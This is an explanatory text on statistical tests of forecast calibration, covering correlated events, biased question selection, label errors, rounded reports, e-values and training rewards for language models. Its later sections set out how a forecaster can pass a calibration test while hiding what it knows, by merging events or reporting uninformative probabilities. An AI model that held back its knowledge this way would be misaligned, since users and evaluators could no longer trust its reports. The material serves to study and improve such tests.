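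Weaker correlations between events can also make an honest forecaster fail more often. If every pair of events in a block of m has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the events were independent. With ten events per block and a correlation of 0.1, the variance nearly doubles, and the test's false-alarm rate rises from 3% to about 9%.

The answers to questions about the future often share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who answers questions about US politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. In the paper's simplified version, a hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips land heads with probability 2/3 or all with probability 1/3. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should say 50%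 for every flip. But 90 flips will produce either about 60 heads or about 30, so a test that assumes the flips are independent will reject this honest forecaster almost 90% of the time. A gambler who guesses that heads is favored and says 67% for every flip will pass nearly half the time.

Test questions for language models can also be linked, for example when they share a template. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar questions into clusters, counts each cluster as one independent sample, and finds that, by this count, the usual analyses of popular benchmarks overstate the number of independent samples. Ignoring the links is wrong, but counting a whole cluster as one sample is too strict, since a model rarely gets all the similar questions right or all of them wrong.

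The tester can allow for links between events by simulating the events in each block together. The computer draws one random number per block, and each event in the block happens if that number is below its reported probability. This keeps every reported probability and makes the links as strong as possible. For weaker links, each event uses the block's number with probability w and its own number otherwise, which gives two equally likely events a correlation of w². The tester can't determine w from the reports, but can estimate it from other data or give the p-value for several values of w. In the example, the p-value would range from 0.01 to 0.32.

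Alternatively, the forecaster can state how the events are linked. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, so it is easier to ask for the probability of each election result, and then for the probability of every other event given each result. The computer draws the election result first and the other events afterwards. The conditional probabilities must average out to the original reports, or the simulation tests a different set of forecasts.

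Language models may not meet that condition. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding questions about combinations of the two returns raised a bettor's guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar, more than the total of 0.21 cents in their main experiment with one stock.

Links between questions can also make the number of events that come true vary less than it would if the events were independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals electing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% looks perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others. If a favourite wins, one in five of the 10% reports has come true, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite being more useful. Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalize useful forecasts. This is true if calibration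 is judged by the raw gap, but a test based on simulation would not count that gap as evidence of an error, because the second forecaster's own reports imply that one of the favourites will win about half the time.

### Forecasts made one after another

Dependence between outcomes over time is less of a problem when each forecast uses the earlier outcomes. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so wet and dry days come in runs. A forecaster who knows only that half of all days are wet says 50% every day. The number of wet days in 100 then has a standard deviation of about 10, twice what it would be if the days were independent. A test at the 5% level rejects this forecaster about 29% of the time.

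A forecaster who sees each day's weather before making the next forecast can say 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster's errors (outcome minus report) then don't come in runs, even though the outcomes still do. The next error averages zero whatever happened before, so the variances of the errors add up as they would for independent events. In a long record, the sum of the errors is approximately normal with that total variance. This also holds if the tester weights each error by something known before the outcome, as Spiegelhalter's z does.

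The simulated test is only approximate here because the reports contain information about earlier outcomes. A report of 80% for Tuesday means that Monday was wet, but a simulation that keeps the reports fixed still draws Monday's weather at random.

Neither this protection nor Dawid's theorem applies when a language model answers 300 questions in separate conversations on the same day, because it receives none of the outcomes between answers. They also don't fully apply to 12-month forecasts issued every month, since consecutive forecasts overlap by 11 months.

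For such records, the tester can resample runs of consecutive periods instead of single periods. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) did this for 36 monthly scores of a forecasting system, using runs of three and six months. The confidence interval became slightly narrower because neighbouring months had a weak negative correlation. But the width of the interval is uncertain, since the data contain only six separate six-month runs.

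### Questions chosen after the fact

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 1,000 events and 900 happen. Someone compiling a test set finds the upsets more interesting, and keeps all 100 of them but only a third of the other events. In the test set, 300 of the 400 events happened, or 75%, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly overconfident. Dawid's theorem doesn't cover this selection, because the compiler had already seen the outcomes. A tester who knew the selection rates could correct the null model, since a 90% event has a probability of

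0.9 × ⅓ / (0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 × 1) = 75%

once it is in the test set. In practice, the rates are usually unknown.

Questions that language models write from news articles have a similar bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer was yes, but any sensible forecaster would have given it a probability near zero. To test how well the answers could be guessed from the questions alone, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of these questions, without access to news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, so it must have learned how the questions were made rather than anything about the future.

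Selection also occurs when testers use old questions and keep only those already settled. If a set includes only questions settled by January 2024, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear in it only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred in this way.

Even the smaller share can make an honest forecaster fail. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 questions could only have been settled as "yes", and that the forecaster gave them 30% on average. About 28 more events will happen than the reports imply. If the other reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this excess is 2.2 standard deviations. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the answer.

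Leaked answers are more likely to produce an undeserved pass than an undeserved failure. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 and found one, dated January 2024, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. A model that reads such a page can honestly report 99% and be right, but this doesn't show how well it forecasts without the answer. A developer's stated training cutoff is not a reliable safeguard either, because some models seem to know about events from shortly after it.

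### Wrong labels

If a fraction η of the recorded outcomes are wrong, an event with probability p appears to happen with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. With 3% wrong, a true 60% looks like 59.4%, which is a negligible change, but a true 99% looks like 96%. Among 1,000 events correctly given a 99% probability, the tester expects 10 not to happen but finds about 39 recorded as not happening. These errors therefore make an honest forecaster look overconfident, mostly in its extreme reports. Such error rates are realistic, as Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for outcomes determined by an AI search tool.

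The tester can account for errors in the recorded outcomes by flipping a fraction η of the simulated outcomes in the null model. Rechecking only the surprising outcomes is a poor substitute, because it removes errors that hurt the forecaster and keeps those that help.

Wrong labels can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Paleka and colleagues calculate how a forecaster could improve its logarithmic score by avoiding extreme reports, assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By their formula, if 3% of the labels are wrong, the forecaster scores best by keeping its reports between about 6% and 94%. Training on that score would thus reward a model for reporting 94% when its actual estimate was 99%.

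### Rounded reports

Language models usually report round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. A report of 90% may therefore stand for a confidence of 88% or 93%, but the usual null model simulates outcomes at exactly 90%.

A wider null model lets each true probability lie anywhere within its rounding interval. If the AI model rounds to the nearest 5%, a report of 90% covers 87.5% to 92.5%. The tester calculates the largest p-value from any allowed set of probabilities and rejects the reports only if that p-value is small. If the count of right answers seems too low, putting every probability at the bottom of its interval gives the largest p-value. The table applies this test to the AI model that gave 90% to 20 answers and got 14 right.

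| Assumed rounding | Lowest allowed probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 0.011 |
| to the nearest 5% | 87.5% | 0.031 |
| to the nearest 10% | 85% | 0.067 |

Drawing each probability at random from its interval before drawing the outcome changes nothing if the draws are independent and centred on the report. For example, an event whose probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 85% to 95% happens 90% of the time. The probabilities have to shift together to make a difference. For statistics like the ECE, the worst case may not be at either end of the intervals, so the computer has to search for it.

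Rounding matters most at 0% and 100%. If the null model takes reported probabilities literally, a single wrong answer at 100% is enough for rejection, but a forecaster that rounds to the nearest 5% can report 100% when its probability is 97.5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) treats the output of the decision model Jev as rounded, so a reading of 1.00 shows only that the probability was at least 0.995. If a system with the same rounding reports 0.00 for 1,000 events, the expected number that happen can be anywhere from zero to five.

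Rounding does not explain every round number, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Even if it were rounding honest probabilities to the nearest 10%, we would expect it to be right on at least 95% of them.

Dai and Wang found that confidence reported on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. This held for every model they tested, after adjusting for the model's accuracy. Each step on the shorter scale is 5 percentage points, so the tester also has a better idea of how wide the rounding intervals should be.

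### Testing more than once

A tester who checks 20 independent groups of questions at the 5% level has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one, even if all the reports are correct. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so the tester rejects a group only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the groups overlap, but it makes real errors harder to detect. Simulating the largest gap in any group usually loses less power because it accounts for the overlap.

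Either method works only if the tester counts every test, including unreported ones. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) applied the usual Hosmer–Lemeshow test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. The same predictions had p-values from 0 to 0.91 depending on how the bins were chosen, so a researcher could have picked bins that made the predictions pass or fail.

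Checking the results as they come in is also repeated testing. If the tester checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a correct forecaster will eventually fail.

Testing only at the end can hide real errors, though. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model's forecasts are too high in the first half of the year and too low in the second, the errors may cancel over the full year.

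They recommend e-values, which remain valid however often the tester looks. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null model is true. It can be understood as the result of a $1 bet against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster reports p and a sceptic thinks the probability is q. The bet turns the dollar into q/p if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. If p is correct, the expected result is

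p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1,

so the sceptic gains nothing on average. If the truth is nearer to q, the sceptic can expect to make money.

Suppose the sceptic bets against the model that reported 90% for each of its 20 answers, staking all the money again each time. The table shows the result for three sceptics with different opinions.

| Sceptic's probability | A right answer multiplies the money by | A wrong answer multiplies it by | After 14 right and 6 wrong |
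|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | 2 | $12.30 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 3 | $21.61 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | $4.17 |

If every report is correct, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20. The sceptic can therefore check the money after every answer and reject the reports at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20. The sceptic who chose 70% reaches $21.61, which gives 1/21.61, or 0.046. This is a weaker result than the 0.011 from a test with a fixed number of answers, because the sceptic is free to stop at any time.

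The sceptic must choose q before each outcome but can use earlier outcomes to choose it. A sceptic who is unsure what to choose can divide the dollar among several bets, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. A dollar split equally among the three bets in the table would grow to $12.69. Henzi and colleagues estimate q by merging neighbouring groups, the same method that produces reliability curves without fixed bins. In their simulations, this test had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

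Forecasts that overlap in time need a higher threshold. For 12-month forecasts issued monthly, the tester makes a separate series of bets for each calendar month, so that each outcome is known before the next bet in its series. Under Arnold and colleagues' rule, the forecaster fails if the average of the highest amounts reached in the 12 series is at least $135, instead of $20.

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied these methods to forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Their more complex statistical models failed mainly in particular episodes, such as the US financial crisis and the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed these failures. E-values show when the forecasts went wrong, but not whether a better forecaster could have foreseen those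 episodes.

### Rational miscalibration

In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can be rational and still predictably miscalibrated. Psychologists often find that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy and conclude that they are irrationally overconfident. Dorst points out that this conclusion also depends on how confident people's evidence entitles them to be. They are irrationally overconfident if they are more confident than that, but researchers measure only how confident they are and how often they are right.

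Dawid's theorem concerns only how well calibrated forecasters expect themselves to be, so it doesn't close this gap. An observer may know something the forecasters don't. For example, someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook may have well-founded opinions that are mostly wrong. An observer who knows the textbook is outdated should expect even a perfectly rational reader to be miscalibrated.

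According to Dorst, the standard inference works under two conditions. Under the first, Deference, if you learned that the average rational confidence in a set of answers was 80%, you should be 80% confident in each of them. This fails if you know that the questions are tricky. Under the second, Independence, once you know the rational confidence, learning whether some answers are right should not change your opinion of the others. In Dorst's example of a failure, someone draws a coin from an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, then tosses it ten times. Before the draw, you should give each toss a 60% chance of heads, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so you are certain to be miscalibrated.

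Dorst shows how much these conditions matter with the example of a person who is 80% confident in each of 50 answers. The person is substantially overconfident if the average rational confidence in those answers is below 75%. An observer who initially considers every average from 60% to 99% equally likely gives this a 37.5% chance. Then 35 of the answers turn out to be right. If both conditions hold, this result raises the chance of substantial overconfidence to 78%. But if the observer knows that the questions are tricky enough to make rational opinions come true 10 percentage points less often, the same result lowers it to 22%.

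The overall share of right answers, or hit rate, can also mislead. Dorst simulated a perfect forecaster who knows the exact bias of every coin, with biases between 50% and 100%, and always bets on the likelier side. Over all runs, this forecaster is calibrated. But its average confidence was 72.7% in runs where 60% of its guesses were right, and 77% in runs where 90% were right. A low hit rate comes partly from coins with smaller biases and partly from bad luck, and the forecaster can adjust its confidence only for the biases. Even a perfectly rational forecaster should therefore show some of the hard–easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones), which also appears in language models.

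Dorst proposes that researchers simulate how far a rational forecaster would depart from calibration on their test, then compare people with that simulation instead of with perfect calibration. To try this, Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people, giving each person 20 random pairs. Their average confidence was 80%, and 68% of their answers were right. On the questions that fewer than 75% of people got right, their confidence was 75% and their accuracy was 45%.

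The perfect forecaster did not match these results. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points to its confidence gave a good match. But hit rates as low as the real one on hard questions were extremely rare in this simulation, which suggests that the answers were not independent. Dorst then let the evidence about cities be misleading as a whole, by an amount that varied randomly between simulated tests. This also matched the results, with errors half as large. Dorst chose this last model after seeing the data and calls the results preliminary.

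The argument about hit rates is correct, but it matters mainly for small tests and for questions sorted by how many people got them right. With many independent questions chosen in advance, the hit rate will rarely differ much from what correct reports imply, and the simulated outcomes already include unlucky runs. The argument about misleading evidence is more serious, because adding questions on the same topic doesn't solve the problem. If a language model learned an error that affects a whole subject, 1,000 questions on that subject may be little better than one. But if the simulation allows for any amount of misleading evidence, almost any record could pass, so the researcher needs to estimate that amount separately, for example from how much the same forecaster's calibration varies between unrelated subjects.

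The standard inference is therefore reasonable when the questions are a random sample from many unrelated subjects, the forecaster knows how the tester chose them, and the tester doesn't sort them by outcome. Dorst's method is better when the questions share a subject or turned out harder than expected. In either case, a user who wants accurate probabilities should still correct the forecasts if the error is likely to recur. Dorst agrees that calibration is a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve future ones.

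## Can a forecaster pass the test while holding back what it knows?

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without reporting what it believes. Suppose it knows which half of a large set of events each have an 80% probability and which half each have a 20% probability. Truthful reports have an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table compares truthful reporting with three ways of hedging. The last column gives the score after a user replaces each reported number with the observed frequency of the events that received it.

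| Reports | Brier score | Score the reports imply | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for the likely events, 20% for the unlikely ones | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 65% for the likely events, 35% for the unlikely ones | 0.1825 | 0.2275 | 0.16 |
| 65% for three quarters of the likely events and one quarter of the unlikely ones, 35% for the rest | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

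The forecaster in the second row shades its reports towards 50%. Outcomes it rates at 65% occur 80% of the time, so its score is better than its reports imply, which is a sign of underconfidence. With about 56 events, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this. The shading also hides very little, because a user who notices the pattern can turn every 65% back into 80%.

The forecaster in the last row reports 50% for a group of events, even though it could tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones. Half of them happen, so collecting more data will not expose what it is holding back. A user also cannot work out from the reports which events were the likely ones.

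The third row has the same two numbers as the second, but it passes. Of the events reported at 65%, three quarters have a probability of 80% and one quarter have a probability of 20%, so their average probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The test misses merging because the reported numbers stay right on average, though it does detect shading, which makes them wrong.

### Which forecasts can pass

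Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much a forecaster can hold back and still pass the test. In their model, an expert who knows the true probabilities sends a daily forecast to a decision-maker who knows nothing about the process. The decision-maker trusts the forecasts as long as the record is calibrated to within a margin that shrinks over time, and the expert faces a heavy penalty for failing the test. The process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time and its long-run frequencies are the same in every run.

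An expert who uses finitely many different forecasts can provably stay calibrated in the long run by replacing the truthful forecasts with any mean-preserving contraction of them, and in no other way. To produce such a contraction, the expert groups the events before knowing the outcomes and reports each group's average true probability for every event in it. The reports are then less spread out than the truthful forecasts but have the same overall average.

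Merging groups of events preserves calibration. If the expert combines 100 events that each have an 80% chance with 50 that each have a 20% chance, we expect 80 + 10 = 90 of the 150 to happen, so a report of 60% is calibrated. Conversely, a calibrated report must equal the average true probability of the events in its group, because the share that happen in a large group approaches that average. No mixture of 80% and 20% averages 90%, so an expert with these beliefs can't keep reporting 90% and pass. Calibration therefore limits how much an expert can exaggerate, but the expert can still pass while withholding any amount of what it knows.

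Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a good or bad state. The true probability of a good state is always 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. For some weightings of these two benefits, the calibrated strategy that benefits the platform most is to report only 15% or 85%. When the true probability is 95%, it reports 85% eight times out of nine and 15% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true probability is 5%. As a result, the true probability is 5% for one in nine of its 85% forecasts.

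When a calibrated forecaster holds back what it knows, users lose information, but they are still no worse off than without the forecasts. Jain and Perchet show that someone who always takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would by sticking to any single action.

Merging works only if the tester lacks the information that the forecaster left out. For example, if each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, rainy or dry, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall. But a tester who looks only at days after rain will find that it rained on about 80% of them.

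### Passing with no knowledge at all

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses each day's weather, possibly at random, after seeing all the earlier forecasts and weather. The forecaster chooses from N evenly spaced probabilities. The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain, which is the ECE with one bin for each probability.

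1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could then work out each day's true chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed value.
2. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error. Chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average over T days, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. The expected error after N³ days would therefore be at most 1/N.
3. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error at or below 1/N.
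4. The game has finitely many days and choices, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if there is a good enough reply to each opposing strategy, there is also a single randomized strategy that is good enough against all of them.

The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. With ten allowed values, its expected error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days. An error of 1 point takes a million days. The forecaster has to randomize, because a rainmaker who could predict each forecast could make every one wrong by at least 50 points, by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

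A small calibration error doesn't guarantee a pass, since a simulated test on 1,000 forecasts can detect errors well below 10 points. But a similar argument applies to the tests themselves. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, consider tests that can accept a forecaster after finitely many outcomes. If such a test passes the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes, then a forecaster with no knowledge can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as it likes. This includes any test that meets that condition and uses a fixed number of forecasts. The forecaster must know the test in advance, and finding the right strategy may take a lot of computation.

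Jain and Perchet conclude that an expert can be credible by this standard without knowledge, but that an informed expert can gain more from choosing what to hold back.

The result matters less for a language model that answers 300 questions in separate conversations, because the forecaster in the proof sees each outcome before making the next forecast. If either all 300 events will happen or none will, the model's average forecast will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases, whatever it reports. But a model that knows only the overall frequency can still pass by reporting it every time.

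### A test that ignorance cannot beat

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that no forecaster can be sure of passing by randomizing. The forecaster must hand over a complete theory before any data arrive, rather than just a forecast each day. The theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history, which for 30 days of weather means more than a billion probabilities.

The test uses a fixed list of infinite weather sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. For the i-th sequence and each strictness level k, the tester finds a day such that, under the theory, the weather has a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) of matching the sequence through that day and departing from it later. The probability that this happens for at least one sequence on the list is therefore at most 1/2^k. The test rejects the theory if this happens at every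 level k and the weather is not itself one of the listed sequences. If the theory is true, the probability of rejection is zero.

For any random method of choosing theories, there are weather sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that these sequences form a large set in the topological sense, but such a set can have a very low probability. They don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also point out that, for any test that reliably passes true theories and any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant expert can choose theories at random in a way that will probably pass if the data come from a process on the list.

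The original test also needs an infinite record. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many days, but it sets no date by which a theory has passed. The test therefore matters mainly in principle, because it shows that some protection is possible if the tester can see what the expert would have forecast under other histories. A tester with a frozen copy of an AI system could obtain many of those forecasts, but not all.

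Choosing a test at random doesn't solve the problem if the tester uses only the daily forecasts and outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an expert who knows the odds of each test can still choose forecasts that will probably pass. They mention two approaches that are more promising: limiting the theories an expert may propose and using a test that takes too much computation to beat.

### Measuring information as well as calibration

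Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score as a remedy, since it also measures refinement. But the score has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.25 is the best possible for fair coin tosses but poor for events whose probabilities are 80% and 20%. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are can't tell from the score alone whether a forecaster is holding something back.

A proper score at least doesn't reward misreporting, but the ECE can. Suppose there are 20 events, ten at 80% and ten at 20%. Truthful reports have an average ECE of 0.097 because of chance variation in two small groups. Reporting 50% for everything puts all the events in one group, where the chance deviations partly cancel, and the average ECE falls to 0.069. A forecaster can therefore lower its average ECE by withholding what it knows. Comparing each ECE with its own simulated average removes only about a third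 of this advantage. On average, the truthful reports match their simulated average of 0.097, but the constant reports still fall below theirs, which is 0.088.

According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), most calibration measures give forecasters who know the true probabilities a reason to misreport them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) reports that, for some measures of forecasts made in sequence, a truthful forecaster's total error grows like √T over T forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* addresses the simpler case in which all reports are made before any outcome is known. It constructs measures whose expected value is lowest for truthful reports, so a doctor, for example, can't expect to look better calibrated by misstating the risk of a tumour.

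Foster and Hart also show how to improve on a miscalibrated forecaster as the outcomes come in, a method they call "calibeating". Each day, a second forecaster looks up how often it rained on earlier days when the first forecaster gave today's number, and announces that frequency. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part of the first forecaster's score. It turns the shaded reports of 65% and 35% back into 80% and 20%, which recovers everything the forecaster was hiding. But if the forecaster instead merged the events by giving them all the same number, calibeating can't tell them apart.

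The tester needs another source of information, such as a second forecaster, to detect merging. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Suppose forecaster A always says 50%, while forecaster B says 80% or 20% and is right. When A says 50% and B says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, so A fails and B passes. About 15 such cases give the tester an 80% chance of detecting A's error.

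A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass the cross-calibration test in the long run, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is present, those who don't know the probabilities fail except on a topologically small set of processes. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* also describes a similar test that several false experts can't beat together, but some true experts fail it. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) points out that cross-calibration ranks two forecasters only when one passes and the other fails.

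*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) instead ranks two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened. If they gave the whole record probabilities f and g, the first forecaster's rank is f/(f + g). If B's favoured outcome occurs in 16 of 20 events, B gave the record 47 times the probability that A did, so B's rank is 0.98. A sceptic who staked $1 on B's probabilities against A's would end up with $47.

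Comparing the two forecasters can't detect merging if both withhold the same information. It also doesn't show why A did worse, because A would have the same record if it couldn't tell the events apart.

### Contracts that only an expert would accept

A tester could try to learn who is informed by offering a contract and seeing who accepts it. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays for a theory but imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. If an ignorant expert can beat the test, even a very cautious one will sign. With Olszewski and Sandroni's non-manipulable test, an ignorant expert who considers only the worst case will refuse, but a more optimistic one may still sign.

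*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that simpler contracts can work if an expert is someone who knows how to find things out. If experts can't learn anything after signing, no contract that every expert would accept will deter any charlatan, because a charlatan may hold the same beliefs as an expert and would then expect the same payment.

Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 75% or 25%. A pilot study costs $5 and indicates the correct probability 75% of the time. The contract pays an adviser $45. The adviser then names the less likely result of the main trial, success or failure, and pays $100 if that result occurs.

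- A charlatan who considers the two figures equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and expects to lose $5.
- An expert with the same initial opinion runs the pilot study and names the result it speaks against. This reduces the chance of paying to 3/8, so the expert expects to gain 45 − 37.50 − 5 = $2.50.

An expert with any initial opinion would accept the contract, but so would any charlatan who is more than 60% sure of one of the figures, however poor their reasons. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan. The contract also doesn't make the expert reveal everything. It shows that the adviser can probably learn something, but only requires the adviser to say which result is less likely.

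### Why forecasters hedge

Jain and Perchet describe a platform that hedges to keep its users' attention. They also mention a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy a particular asset and so has a reason to favour it.

Contests can distort forecasts even when they use a proper score, because the forecast with the best expected score may not be the one most likely to win. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events that each have an 80% chance. Ninety-nine of them say 80% for every event, and the last says 100%. The last forecaster has a worse expected Brier score, 0.20 instead of 0.16, but wins outright if all ten events happen, which has a probability of 11%. A prize for first place therefore encourages exaggeration. It can also encourage withholding, since a contestant who leads before the last question can guarantee a win by copying the runner-up's forecast instead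 of giving their own.

Unequal blame is the usual explanation for a well-known bias in American weather forecasts. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts by The Weather Channel, a television network and website, for 42 places from November 2004 to January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Those 4,930 forecasts implied 986 cases of rain, but only about 270 occurred. Rain in one city often means rain in others, but even if each of the 441 days counted as a single observation, the gap would be more than seven standard deviations.

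*The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) says the Weather Channel's forecasts are biased toward rain because viewers don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. It quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, who said that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". A book excerpt published by Econlib calls the bias deliberate.

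Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a different cause. The channel's staff changed descriptions such as "partly cloudy" rather than editing the probabilities directly, and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would fit the new description. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it appears to have treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent.

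The pattern of errors fits only some versions of the blame explanation. Suppose the forecaster minimizes a Brier score in which errors on rainy days count w times as much as errors on dry days. The best report then multiplies the true odds by w. Turning 5.5% into 20% requires a w of about 4.3, but the same w would turn 50% into 81%, and the channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Viewers may complain only when it rains after a forecast they took to mean "dry". That would fit the data, but so would the editing program, and both could have contributed. Rose's remark is good evidence that the channel had a motive, but we can't tell from the frequencies alone how much of the bias came from it.

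Bickel and Kim also found that the channel rarely forecast a 50% chance. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, only 95 were 50%, while 4,082 were 60%. Staff rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so this pattern came from the computer guidance.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, confirmed the earlier results with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, made between 2008 and 2010 for 734 weather stations. But the channel's next-day forecasts for the warm months, which were 6.4 percentage points too high on average in the first study, were only 0.6 points too high in the second. Forecasts by the government's National Weather Service were too low on average, by 3 points in the warm months. The service's website didn't show chances of 0% and usually omitted 10%, and the study counted every missing number as 0%,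 so these figures don't cleanly compare a commercial forecaster with a public one.

### What training rewards in language models

Training can make a language model's reports too cautious or too bold even when the model isn't being strategic. For example, training with a logarithmic score on data with 3% wrong labels rewards a model for never reporting more than 97%, because even events that are certain to happen are labeled correctly only 97% of the time. A model that learned this might keep to that limit in every conversation, regardless of what depended on the answer, while a strategic hedger would change its reports according to what it stood to gain.

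*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes a distortion of this kind in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Models trained this way to predict uncertain outcomes, including those of real biological experiments, became overconfident. Two other training methods produced well-calibrated models, as did GRPO without the division.

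Dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's two sampled reports are 79% and 81%. If the event happens, 81% has the better Brier score by 0.008. If it doesn't, 79% is better by 0.032. Since 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.2 × 0.032, the two effects balance, and training doesn't push the model away from 80% on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher report is then better by the same margin four times as often as the lower one, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

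Developers can also design the reward to favour honest confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. One might worry that a model would give answers it knew to be wrong, with 0% confidence, to get a perfect Brier score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is

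p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, and one that is certainly wrong earns nothing. As long as the training labels are right, this reward gives the model no incentive to withhold the best answer or its confidence in it.

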